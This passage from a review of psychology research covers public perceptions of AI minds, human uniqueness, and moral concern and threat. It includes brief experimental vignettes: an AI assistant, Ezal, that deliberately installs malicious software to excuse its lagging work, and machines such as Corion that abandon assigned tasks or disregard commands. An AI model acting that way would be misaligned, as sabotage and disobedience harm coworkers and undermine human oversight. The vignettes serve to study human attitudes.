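To measure belief in human uniqueness separately, Sikorski and colleagues replaced "robot" with "artificial intelligence" in Giger's statements and in the questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots. The changed uniqueness scale had an alpha of 0.83, about the same as the original. Acceptance of AI at work correlated at −0.56 with anxiety about interacting with AI and at −0.44 with fear of humanlike AI, but only at −0.23 with belief in human uniqueness. The team concluded that people's feelings about dealing with AI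 matter more for acceptance than a sense of human uniqueness.

The published correlations allow a further check. Students who believed more in human uniqueness also tended to be more anxious about interacting with AI (*r* = 0.495). Holding that anxiety constant, the correlation between uniqueness and acceptance becomes

(−0.225 + 0.562 × 0.495) / √((1 − 0.562²)(1 − 0.495²)) ≈ 0.07,

which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 296. Among equally anxious students, in other words, those who thought AI would never have consciousness or morality were about as willing to work with it as those who thought it might.

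The belief may still have an effect. It may make people uneasy about AI and therefore less willing to work with it, in which case controlling for anxiety removes that effect from the estimate. Or the unease may come first, and people may take comfort in believing that AI will always lack something. Sikorski and colleagues suggest that people defend the boundary between humans and AI when AI seems to intrude on it, but their survey did not measure felt threat.

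The strong result for anxiety is also less impressive than it looks. One statement in the original questionnaire is about feeling uneasy in a job that requires using robots. With "artificial intelligence" in place of "robots", the statement is nearly the reverse of the acceptance scale, so the two measures would correlate strongly whatever the psychology behind them.

### The gap between humans and AI

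Statements like Giger's suggest the idea of human uniqueness to respondents. An indirect method avoids this by using the two dimensions of mind perception, agency and experience. In *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward asked 487 people aged 13 to 19 to rate both humans and AI from 0 to 10 on their ability to "plan and do things on purpose" (agency) and their capacity to feel emotions, sensations and drives (experience). The researchers then subtracted each AI rating from the matching human rating, which gave one score for perceived human uniqueness in agency and another for experience.

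The adolescents' average ratings for agency were 8.41 for humans and 4.63 for AI, a gap of 3.78. For experience, the averages were 8.69 and 2.71, a gap of 5.98. On average, they therefore saw humans as more distinctive in what they feel than in what they can plan or do, and adults show the same pattern when they rate AI.

The survey, which ran in October and November 2024, also measured AI use and anthropomorphic tendency, a person's general inclination to see human traits in things that are not human. One question was to what extent the wind has intentions. Each additional point on the five-point scale of AI use was associated with a gap 0.61 points smaller for agency and 0.79 points smaller for experience. Each additional point on the 0-to-10 scale of anthropomorphic tendency was associated with a gap 0.92 points smaller for agency and 1.23 points smaller for experience.

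Subtracting the AI rating from the human rating loses information, though. An adolescent who gives humans 9 and AI 5 has the same gap as one who gives humans 5 and AI 1, although the first thinks more highly of both. A smaller gap also doesn't always reflect a higher opinion of AI. Adolescents who used AI more had smaller gaps because they rated AI higher, while their ratings of humans were no different from other people's. Older adolescents also had smaller gaps, but they rated AI the same as younger ones did and rated humans lower, by about 0.3 points for agency with each year of age. Pan and colleagues suggest stress, a growing awareness of human limitations and public talk about human failings as possible reasons for the lower ratings.

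The researchers surveyed the adolescents only once, so they can't tell whether using AI changes what adolescents think of it. Those who already saw a mind in AI may have used it more. The researchers proposed a model in which AI use goes with a stronger anthropomorphic tendency, which goes with a smaller gap, and it fitted the data very well. But a model in which anthropomorphic tendency comes first, and leads adolescents both to use AI more and to see a smaller gap, would fit exactly as well. To find out which is right, researchers would need to follow the same adolescents over time or randomly assign some to use AI more, as Pan and colleagues recommend.

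"AI use" was also measured broadly, with seven questions that covered chatbots, recommendation systems, and unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint. Unlocking a phone seems unlikely to make anyone think AI has feelings, so averaging all seven may understate or blur the effect of talking to a chatbot.

Someone who thinks that today's AI feels nothing, but that AI in fifty years will have feelings, would have a very large gap but a low score on Giger's scale. This is because the gap concerns AI as people picture it now, while Giger's statements are about what no machine will ever have.

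### Which claim each scale captures

Giger's statements and the gap both concern what humans and machines are like, so they measure the factual claim. Giger's statements don't include the claim that humans matter more. This is easy to miss because Giger and colleagues describe the belief as one that favours humans, and Sikorski and colleagues describe it as a sense of human uniqueness or even superiority.

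| Instrument | What respondents judge | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Giger's scale, for robots or AI | What machines will never have | Factual |
| Human–AI gap | How much agency and experience humans and AI have | Factual |
| Anthropocentric Beliefs Scale | Humans' rank, special nature, knowledge and priority | Both |
| AGAWA | Whether generative AI is useful and acceptable at work | Neither |

The anthropocentrism scale comes closest to measuring human exceptionalism as a whole. Its statement about objective knowledge is factual, and its statement about the good of humans is moral. The other two are harder to classify because "special" and "crown of creation" can describe either what humans are or how much they matter.

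Even the moral statement does not measure belief in human priority alone, because people can agree with it while assuming that other creatures have lesser capacities. Someone who cares only about suffering, for example, could agree that human good comes first because they think other creatures suffer less. Measures that come closer to the moral claim alone include the AIMS statement that AIs should be subservient to humans and a scale of substratism. The items for identity threat, which have proved unreliable, are about a feeling rather than either belief.

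The difference between the claims becomes important when people learn something new about AI. Suppose that a questionnaire has four statements, each rated from 1 to 7:

1. No AI will ever feel pain.
2. No AI will ever be conscious.
3. A human's pain matters more than equal pain in any other being.
4. We should help a human before any other being, however much the other being feels.

Marta gives the first two statements 7 and the last two 1. Tomás does the reverse. Both score 16, as does someone who answers 4 to everything, so a study that used only the total would treat all three as equally committed to human exceptionalism.

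Now a researcher asks them whether the law should protect AI systems from cruel treatment, even if people have to give something up. Marta says 1, because she thinks there is nothing to protect. Tomás says 3, because he thinks an AI might well feel pain but doesn't want people to give up much to prevent it. The researcher then convinces both of them that a particular AI system can feel pain. Marta has lost her only reason for refusing, and since she thinks equal pain matters equally, she should move to 6 or 7. Tomás already suspected this, so he should stay at about 3. Marta is now more willing than Tomás to protect the AI, though she was less willing before, and their total scores on the questionnaire were the same throughout.

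In a real experiment, Marta might not believe the news. Someone who gives 7 to "no AI will ever feel pain" will probably suspect a trick or a mistake, and if she does, she will keep answering 1. A researcher who saw only that answer might conclude that she puts humans first whatever machines feel, which is Tomás's view, not hers. Asking her afterwards how much pain she thinks the system can feel would show whether she believed the news.

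## How seeing agency or feeling in a machine changes judgments of it

Marta would want the law to protect an AI if she came to believe it could feel pain. Researchers cannot easily change people's beliefs about real machines, but they can ask people how much of a mind they think various machines have. They can also describe a fictional machine, tell people that it has feelings or goals of its own, and record which judgments change.

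### Where people place AI systems

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest comparison, in which 975 US adults rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things. The AI systems included ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, the humanoid robot Sophia, a robotic puppy that comforts its owners (Jennie), and Meta's Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. The other things ranged from a plate and a rock to a corporation, a chimpanzee and an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description.

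Participants answered eight questions about each one on a scale from 0 to 100. Four were the usual questions about agency and experience. Two measured moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, by asking how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The last two measured moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly, by asking how wrong it would be to harm the thing and how much moral concern it deserves.

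| Rating (0–100) | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest-rated of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | Rock, 4.0 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | Plate, 3.6 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla, 54.6 | Plate, 9.3 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | Rock, 11.7 | 95.4 |

Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pain and pleasure as a rock. Even Jennie, which moves and makes sounds like a real puppy, came out far below an ant. They gave AI systems more agency than experience, placing all of them above the inanimate objects and below an ant, with Cicero about level with a toddler. (Toddlers are not known for self-control.)

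The moral ratings were higher than the ratings of mind. Participants held the Tesla about as morally responsible as a chimpanzee and ChatGPT about as responsible as a cat, though both were rated well below a corporation. Ratings of moral patiency were lower, with every AI system below the ant and even the river, though presumably nobody thinks a river has feelings.

Perceived mind predicted moral judgments of AI systems. With the other dimension held equal, 10 extra points of experience went with 4.3 extra points of moral patiency, and 10 extra points of agency went with 2.0. For moral agency, the two dimensions were about equally predictive, at 2.8 points for agency and 2.6 for experience. The split was clearer in Gray, Gray and Wegner's data, where agency went with blame and experience with protection. Ladak and colleagues found that experience was more strongly tied to both moral ratings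 for AI systems than for other things.

Perceived agency and experience together explained only 18 percent of the variation in moral patiency among the AI systems, and 11 percent for moral agency. The same regression predicts that a participant who gave a machine zero on both would still give it about 17 for moral patiency and 32 for moral agency, so something other than perceived mind must also affect these ratings. Cicero had the highest agency of any AI system, yet its moral agency rating was higher than only those of Roomba and AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of the harm a system could do affects how responsible people hold it, and the Tesla can kill someone while Cicero can only win a board game. The wording of the question may also contribute, since a person asked how wrong it would be for a car to harm someone may be thinking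 mostly about the victim.

Having a body may matter too. The four systems with the highest moral patiency, Jennie, Sophia, the Tesla and Spot (a four-legged industrial robot), are all physical objects. Some participants might have been thinking of the owner's property, but the researchers checked for this and thought it unlikely to explain the results.

People may hold back from harming a machine even when they think it feels nothing. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which participants could earn more money by harming an AI over three rounds. Participants did not see the AI as sentient, but on average they harmed it in only about 1.8 rounds. Many explained that harming it was "just wrong" or would reflect badly on their character. Their reluctance was only partial, but it suggests that a firm believer in human uniqueness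 could treat machines decently for reasons unrelated to machine minds.

### Which features make harming an AI seem worse

Real AI systems differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference affects people's judgments. An experiment published in 2024, which Ladak and colleagues cite, avoided this problem by using invented AI systems with random combinations of 11 features. Its 1,163 US participants each made 13 choices between two such systems, saying each time which would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered only behaviour. For example, an AI might "express" emotions to a great extent, but participants never read that it felt them. Someone convinced that machines cannot feel could therefore answer without accepting a premise they thought absurd.

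All 11 features made participants more likely to choose an AI as the worse one to harm. The figures below give the increase in that likelihood, in percentage points, when the AI had the feature to a great extent rather than not at all. For the body, they compare a human-like body with none.

| Feature | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
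| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

The strong effect of expressing emotions makes sense if people give more moral consideration to machines that seem able to feel. The effects of acting on moral judgments and cooperating are harder to explain this way, because neither implies that a machine can suffer. The researchers' explanation was that people find AI threatening and so give the most consideration to machines that show good intentions. This is plausible, but they did not measure how threatened people felt. Autonomy also made harming an AI seem worse, although one might have expected people to feel less protective of a machine that nobody controls.

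Participants had to pick one of the two, so these figures don't measure how much anyone cared. A participant who saw nothing wrong with smashing either machine would still have had to name one case as worse. The experiment shows which features raise an AI's rank, but participants might care less about even the highest-ranked AI than about an ant.

### The Corion experiments

Pauketat and colleagues ran experiments that asked people both how much they cared about an AI and how threatened they felt by it. They described one fictional assistant, Corion, and varied what participants read about it.

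The researchers first ran three pilot studies with 374 US adults so that their descriptions would match what ordinary people mean by autonomy and sentience. In the first, 124 people defined the words. They described autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, but also thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with each word. They associated free will with both, and also linked sentience to self-awareness and human-like intelligence. In the third, 150 people tested the finished descriptions. The pilots suggest that many people already assume a sentient machine would have some independence.

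Participants in the main experiments learned that Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, half of them read seven statements and a short story that described Corion as autonomous. It could turn itself on at any time, and when a breeze cooled the room, it did so, gave up its calculations, and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The other half read that Corion stayed off until someone turned it on. Experiment 2 varied Corion's sentience. In response to the same breeze, Corion either felt intense pleasure and stayed content for a long time afterwards, or felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime when its colleagues could stop.

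Participants rated Corion's mind from 0 to 100. They then answered questions about robots and AIs in general on a scale from 1 to 7:

- **Moral treatment**, such as whether robots and AIs deserve respect.
- **Fairness**, or whether considerations of fairness apply to them too.
- **Perceived harm**, such as whether they may harm future generations of people.
- **Bans** on advanced developments, such as AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI.

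The descriptions had a very large effect on how people saw Corion. In Experiment 1 (254 people), its average autonomy rating rose from 12 to 75 (*d* = 3.20). Participants also attributed much more mind to the autonomous Corion (*d* = 1.47) and thought it more sentient (*d* = 1.30), although the description of autonomy included nothing about feeling. Opinions of AI in general shifted far less, with effects of 0.44 on moral treatment, 0.33 on fairness and 0.28 on perceived harm, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. The effect on support for bans was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero.

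In Experiment 2 (256 people), sentience had an even larger effect on perceived mind (*d* = 2.14). It also led to similarly small increases in concern for fairness (0.26), perceived harm (0.32) and support for bans (0.30). Its effect on moral treatment (0.24) was not quite statistically significant. Sentience also made Corion seem much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64), so participants may have found the sentient Corion threatening because they assumed it had a will of its own.

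To separate autonomy from sentience, Experiments 3 (741 people) and 4 (1,451 people) gave each participant information about both, describing Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 also removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the materials, in case they had clashed with people's own definitions.

The paper's main text gives the results of Experiments 3 and 4 as *F* statistics, which the table converts to *d*. When the groups are about the same size, *d* is approximately 2√(*F*/*df*), where *df* is the number of participants minus the number of groups. For example, the *F* of 10.44 for autonomy and perceived harm in Experiment 3 gives 2√(10.44/737), or 0.24. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

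| Outcome | Autonomy: Exp. 1 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 | Sentience: Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion's mind | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Moral treatment of AIs | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 (n.s.) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness towards AIs | 0.33 | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm from AIs | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Support for bans | 0.12 (n.s.) | n.s. | n.s. | 0.30 | −0.15 | n.s. |

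Describing Corion as either sentient or autonomous made people a little more willing to treat AIs well in every experiment. In Experiment 4, people showed clearly the least moral consideration after reading about a Corion with neither capacity, but those who read about a Corion with both did not show significantly more than those who read about a Corion with only one.

The effects on perceived risk are weaker. Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it, but the effect shrank as the samples grew, and in the largest one it was about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared after Experiment 2. Sentience increased support for bans in Experiment 2, decreased it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4. We would expect this pattern if the true effect were close to zero and the first two results were partly due to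 chance.

Pauketat and colleagues offer other explanations for why the effect of sentience changed. News about AI might have altered people's reactions, since ChatGPT had come out by Experiment 3. Or the explicit labels might have confused people whose idea of sentience includes autonomy. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because the effect on perceived harm did not come back when Experiment 4 removed them.

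The simplest explanation is that Experiment 2 didn't specify how autonomous Corion was, so participants who read that it could feel assumed it was also independent and became more worried. In Experiments 3 and 4, everyone was told how autonomous Corion was. Sentience still made it seem more autonomous, but only by about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 in Experiment 2. Exploratory analyses in Experiment 4 fit this explanation, attributing part of sentience's effect on perceived harm to perceived autonomy. The same assumption may also explain why most of the public told Dreksler and colleagues that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous. They may have been picturing a machine that has desires and can act on them.

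The effect of autonomy is consistent with earlier research in which autonomous robots threatened people's sense of both safety and human distinctiveness. But the autonomous Corion was described as able to switch itself on whenever it liked and drop its assigned work to pursue a hobby, so some participants may have been worried more by its disobedience than by its autonomy. An AI that chose its own way of doing its assigned job might have alarmed them less.

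The lack of any effect of autonomy on support for bans is also less informative than it looks. People who saw more harm in AI were more likely to support bans (*r* was between 0.45 and 0.58), and surveys find the same link between perceived risk and support for regulation. If perceived harm does cause support for bans, and support changes by about half as much as perceived harm, then an increase of 0.28 in perceived harm would raise support by only about 0.14, close to the 0.12 in Experiment 1. In Experiment 4 the expected effect would be about 0.06, which would usually go undetected even with a sample of 1,451. The bans also matched the description poorly, since a person alarmed by an assistant that chooses its own goals has no particular reason to outlaw AI-enhanced humans.

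The researchers also averaged 42 effects from the four experiments and concluded that sentience had a larger effect than autonomy (0.90 versus 0.70). Those averages combine very large effects on how people saw Corion with small effects on everything else, so they are a poor guide to judgments of danger, which autonomy affected more reliably.

### From one machine to all machines

In Experiment 4, the description of sentience accounted for about half of the variation in how much mind people saw in Corion, once the effect of autonomy was removed. It accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in moral treatment and almost none of the variation in perceived harm. But participants rated Corion's mind and then gave their moral and risk judgments about AI in general, so the experiments don't quite test how much perceiving a mind affects those judgments.

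Someone can accept that Corion feels pleasure, as they would for a character in a novel, and still think that real machines feel nothing. That person has no reason to change their answers about "robots/AIs". Nobody asked whether it was wrong to overwork Corion or whether Corion itself seemed dangerous. Those questions might have shown much larger effects.

What one AI does can affect opinions of other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) described an office assistant called Ezal, either an AI or a human, to 684 US participants. In one version, Ezal deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software, with little effect. Participants then rated how likely Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

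Bad behaviour by an AI called Ezal raised its immorality rating from 2.38 to 5.17. It also raised the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, an increase about two-fifths as large. Moral consideration fell by 1.25 points for Ezal and by 0.63 for AIs in general. When Ezal was human, the same behaviour made no significant difference to opinions of humans in general. In an earlier experiment with 720 people, the effect had spread to a similar degree from one personal assistant to personal assistants as a group, and from one chatbot assistant to chatbot assistants as a group. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know that humans vary.

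This makes it harder to attribute the small effects of Corion's mind entirely to the change of subject, since moral judgments of one invented AI can evidently spread to all AIs. Ezal's conduct may be better evidence about other AIs than Corion's feelings are. People can imagine existing software sabotaging an office, but a machine that enjoys a breeze is further from anything they know, and they may have treated it as an exception. Ladak and colleagues' participants did not think all AI systems were alike when they saw them side by side.

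Nearly all of this research also relies on Americans recruited through Prolific, including the studies by Ladak and colleagues and by Manoli and colleagues, and the Corion and 2024 feature experiments. Prolific users show less moral concern for AI and see less risk in it than other Americans do. A description that shifts their judgments by a quarter of a standard deviation could therefore shift other people's more or less, and the findings may not hold in other countries.

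### Changing how people see real AI systems

Outside experiments, people usually encounter AI through advertisements, news stories and videos about products they can use. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three videos about large language models, each less than five minutes long, or no video. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions.

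Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. They rated the models higher on cognitive capacities, such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47), and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not on physical ones, such as getting tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had inferred others on their own. A second study of 604 people found the same effect nine months later.

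These changes are much smaller than the ones Pauketat and colleagues produced with Corion. Even after the companion video, people rated the emotional capacities of language models near the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on perceived mind, perhaps because most people already thought of the models in roughly those terms. Although the companion video increased perceived mind, participants trusted the models' answers less after it than after the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). Chen and colleagues did not ask about danger, regulation or moral consideration. Judging by the Corion results, such a small change in perceived mind would have a barely detectable effect on judgments of any of these.

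Talking with a real system might have more effect than watching a video. Banks and Li recruited people at fairs, shopping areas, campus centres and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with a Replika companion called Jackie. Participants first read a description of Jackie as either warm and thoughtful, with a deep mind and emotions, or a program with no mind. The warm description somewhat reduced people's doubts that they could feel in tune with Jackie, but it did not make them expect the exchange to inspire or improve them. After the chat, participants gave Jackie an average of 3.92 out of 7 for agency and 2.29 for experience, slightly lower than their earlier ratings of AI in general. The chat evidently did not persuade most of them that Jackie could feel.

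Many critics worry about a subtler influence, the habit of writing that an AI "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes opinions. They edited two sets of published articles, one explaining language models and the other explaining recommendation systems, the software that suggests products and videos. Each set had two versions. Where one version says that nobody understands how the models think and make decisions, the other refers to the mechanisms behind them. Participants, recruited between January and May 2026, answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The final sample was 815 people, including 97 who instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

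The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can favour the conclusion that there is no meaningful effect. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI, whether the AI is responsible for harm, and whether AI is good for society. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will become as good as human teachers.

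After a single session, people who read the articles about catastrophe thought AI was worse for society than they had before (Bayes factor above 147,000). They also had less confidence in safety testing, though some of that change may come from differences between the questions asked before and after. Hou and colleagues concluded that the content of a text about AI probably matters more than whether it uses human-like language.

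For perceived danger, the case is weaker than it first appears. The articles about catastrophe did not clearly change people's fear of losing control of AI (the Bayes factor was inconclusive), so the experiment does not show that reading a few pages of any kind could have changed that fear. The researchers also note that small effects could build up over years of reading about AI, and that a session of less than an hour cannot detect this.

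Hou and colleagues did not ask how much agency or feeling participants saw in the systems. The edited wording may have left perceived mind unchanged, so it could not have affected judgments of risk that way. Or it may have changed perceived mind a little, as the companion video did, without changing what people feared. To tell which happened, the study would have needed to ask participants about perceived mind between the reading and the survey.

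## How people react when machines match human abilities

When a machine does things people thought only humans could do, it can change how they see humans as well as AI. They may feel threatened, decide that something else makes humans special, or insist that the machine lacks what really matters. They may also start to see other people as a little machine-like. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with pictures, videos and descriptions of robots, and some of it predates ChatGPT.

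### Robots as a rival group

The psychologist Walter Stephan and his colleagues developed integrated threat theory to explain prejudice between human groups, such as hostility toward immigrants among people who have no personal quarrel with them. According to the theory, people become hostile to another group when they believe it endangers their own, whether or not it does. The perceived threat can be realistic, such as a loss of jobs, or symbolic, such as a challenge to their group's values.

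Robots have no customs or religion to impose on anyone, so researchers who applied the theory to machines had to adapt the idea of symbolic threat. They drew on social identity theory, which holds that people want their own group to be favourably distinct from others. On this account, a robot that is hard to tell from a person can be threatening even if it is harmless. A warehouse robot that looks like a forklift may take someone's job without making anyone wonder what it means to be human, while a lifelike robot that recites poems in a museum might raise that question without taking anyone's job.

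In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten tested this idea in Italy and compared lifelike robots to impostors. In earlier research on human groups, gay participants thought that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary of their group. An android, a robot built to look like a copy of a human body, might blur the boundary around humanity in the same way without intending to deceive anyone.

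In the first study, 182 people each saw pictures of one robot, which was either mechanical, humanoid (shaped like a person but visibly a machine) or an android. They then rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7, including that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence" and that it would soon control humans. The average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The difference between androids and mechanical robots is fairly large (*d* is about 0.74), but even the androids' average was below the midpoint of 4, so participants mostly disagreed with the statements.

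In the second study, 51 psychology students, nearly all women, rated all three types of robot. Androids again seemed the most damaging (4.16, against 3.08 for humanoids and 2.78 for mechanical robots). The students also thought androids blurred the line between humans and machines the most, and this partly accounted for the damage they expected.

Participants in the first study credited androids with more capacity to feel than mechanical robots (2.39 against 1.35), but how human the robot looked explained the damage they expected, and this difference did not. This conflicts with the simple account in which perceiving a mind leads people to feel threatened. However, photographs show how a robot looks and very little of what it can do, so they may have led people to judge by appearance. The four statements also mix the two kinds of threat, since being controlled by robots is a realistic threat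 and a loss of human value is the other kind.

### Robots that outperform or disobey people

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) measured the two threats separately. They randomly assigned 311 Americans to watch one of four versions of a short documentary-style video. It included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android that replicates the engineer who made it, or NAO, a small humanoid that is clearly a machine. Viewers heard either that the new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis and chess, or only that the robots could do these tasks.

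When the robots outperformed humans, people who had seen the android found robots in general more threatening and supported robotics research less than people who had seen NAO. When viewers heard no comparison with humans, the two robots did not differ significantly in how much threat they provoked. In that case, support for research was slightly lower among people who had seen NAO, but the difference was marginal and may be due to chance.

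The Italian participants had found androids more threatening from photographs alone, without being told that the robots could outperform people. The results may disagree because the Italians judged the robot they were shown, while the Americans judged robots in general. Chance could also explain the disagreement. The difference between androids and humanoids in Ferrari and colleagues' first study was about 0.43 standard deviations, and an experiment like this one, with around 70 people in each group, would miss a difference of that size more than a quarter of the time.

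Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied the effect of robots' autonomy rather than their appearance. American participants watched a video of robots performing various tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while others learned that the robots could only follow commands. Those who saw the autonomous robots reported more realistic threat and more identity threat from robots in general. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

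Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for part of the opposition to research, and realistic threat was often the stronger. This suggests that people who want to stop robotics research are more worried about jobs and safety than about human distinctiveness. The link is only a correlation, though, and people who already disliked robots might report both more threat and more opposition.

As in the later Corion experiments, the description also combined independence with disobedience, so either trait could have worried people. Opposition to research is an imprecise measure too, because a person who fears disobedient robots might support funding research on making them obey.

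### Changing what counts as human

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people seemed defensive about the news and kept talking about what AI could not yet do. Santoro and Monin wondered whether people who felt less unique would change their idea of what it means to be human. They tested this, as Simmons (2023) describes in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*.

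Researchers listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as doing computations, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, having desires and feeling love. To check the division, the researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

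About 800 other people then read an article, either about the advance of AI or about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who read about trees. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect, and it also appeared when they just told participants that AI was improving. They had also expected reading about AI to lower people's ratings of the shared attributes, such as logic, but it did not.

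People could show the AI effect without feeling threatened. Suppose someone reads an article about bats and then has to say what is essential to being a bird. Feathers and beaks may seem more important after the article, because bats can fly but have neither, even if the reader has no wish to defend birds. Reading about AI may similarly bring to mind whatever AI lacks.

The effect also differs slightly from belief in human uniqueness, since a person may decide that love is more essential to being human without changing their mind about whether a machine could ever love. But it may help human exceptionalism survive, because several of the distinctive attributes, including happiness and love, belong to experience, and people credit AI with much less experience than agency. Someone who once thought humans were special because they reason can now say they are special because they feel. A machine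 that reasons better than people would then do little to challenge that person's belief, though a machine that appears to feel would still challenge it.

Something similar seems to be happening in how people judge art. *Moving the Goal Posts*, a study of art criticism before and after the release of ChatGPT, reports that people in Reddit art forums and critics on Artnet came to give more importance to criteria that do not apply to AI. Other changes in the art world at the time might explain this, but a similar effect appeared in an experiment. Participants who first evaluated an AI-made sculpture gave more weight to such criteria when they then rated a human-made one than participants who saw only human work.

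Another study of art, *Defending humankind* (2023), reports that people liked the same artwork less when its label said that AI had made it, because they saw it as less creative and felt less awe. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative, which is belief in human uniqueness applied to one ability. The result fits the idea that people with this belief defend the boundary between humans and machines when a machine seems to cross it, but they might simply be applying their belief. If only humans can be creative, an AI-made picture can't be creative, however good it looks.

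### Denying machines what humans have

People can also keep their idea of humanity unchanged and deny that the machine meets the standard. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on this, using imaginary robots that look and behave exactly like people. In most of them, participants saw a photograph of a person. Some were told it showed a human, and others that it showed an advanced robot. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

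| Study | Participants | Rating | Human | Perfectly humanlike robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Comfort interacting with them | 7.01 | 5.67 |
| 2 | 301 | Comfort shopping where they work | 9.11 | 5.35 |
| 2 | 301 | Consciousness and a soul | 8.60 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 201 | Evaluation of the service | 6.83 | 5.27 |
| 3 | 201 | Consciousness, a soul, empathy, meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 610 | Evaluation of the service | 6.44 | 5.67 |

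The participant numbers for Studies 1 and 2 include a third group, who saw real robots that look only partly human. Those robots made people the least comfortable.

People were fairly willing to be served by a perfect robot, but they barely credited it with consciousness or a soul. In Study 3, they also rated it 0.95 out of 10 for being a living organism, and those who saw it as less alive credited it with fewer of the other qualities. The human in the same study scored only 7.62, which suggests that some participants doubted the photograph or did not read carefully.

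De Freitas and colleagues argue that people deny robots these qualities because it suits them and because they want to favour their own species. The large gap in perceived consciousness does not prove this. In Study 3, participants read that the robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", but the details concerned appearance, movement, conversation and work. Someone can accept all of that and still think consciousness requires a living body. That person believes in human uniqueness, perhaps wrongly, but isn't necessarily favouring their own species.

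Study 5 tested belief in human priority more directly and found that it predicted lower ratings for robots. Two days before the main survey, participants rated statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". About 65 percent scored above 4.4 on this scale, and on average they rated a store with a perfect robot 1.27 points lower than a store with a human. The rest did not rate the two stores significantly differently. Other participants first believed that the employee was human and later learned that it was a robot. They gave the robot similarly low ratings whatever their moral views, perhaps because they resented the deception.

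The best evidence for a motive comes from Study 6, in which 519 people watched a video of an apparently perfect robot. One group learned nothing more, another learned that such robots wear out and eventually "die" as their parts fail, and the last learned that the robots work in radioactive mines, where the damage kills them early. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how well the robot could understand harm to itself, and how wrong it would be to harm, exploit or neglect it.

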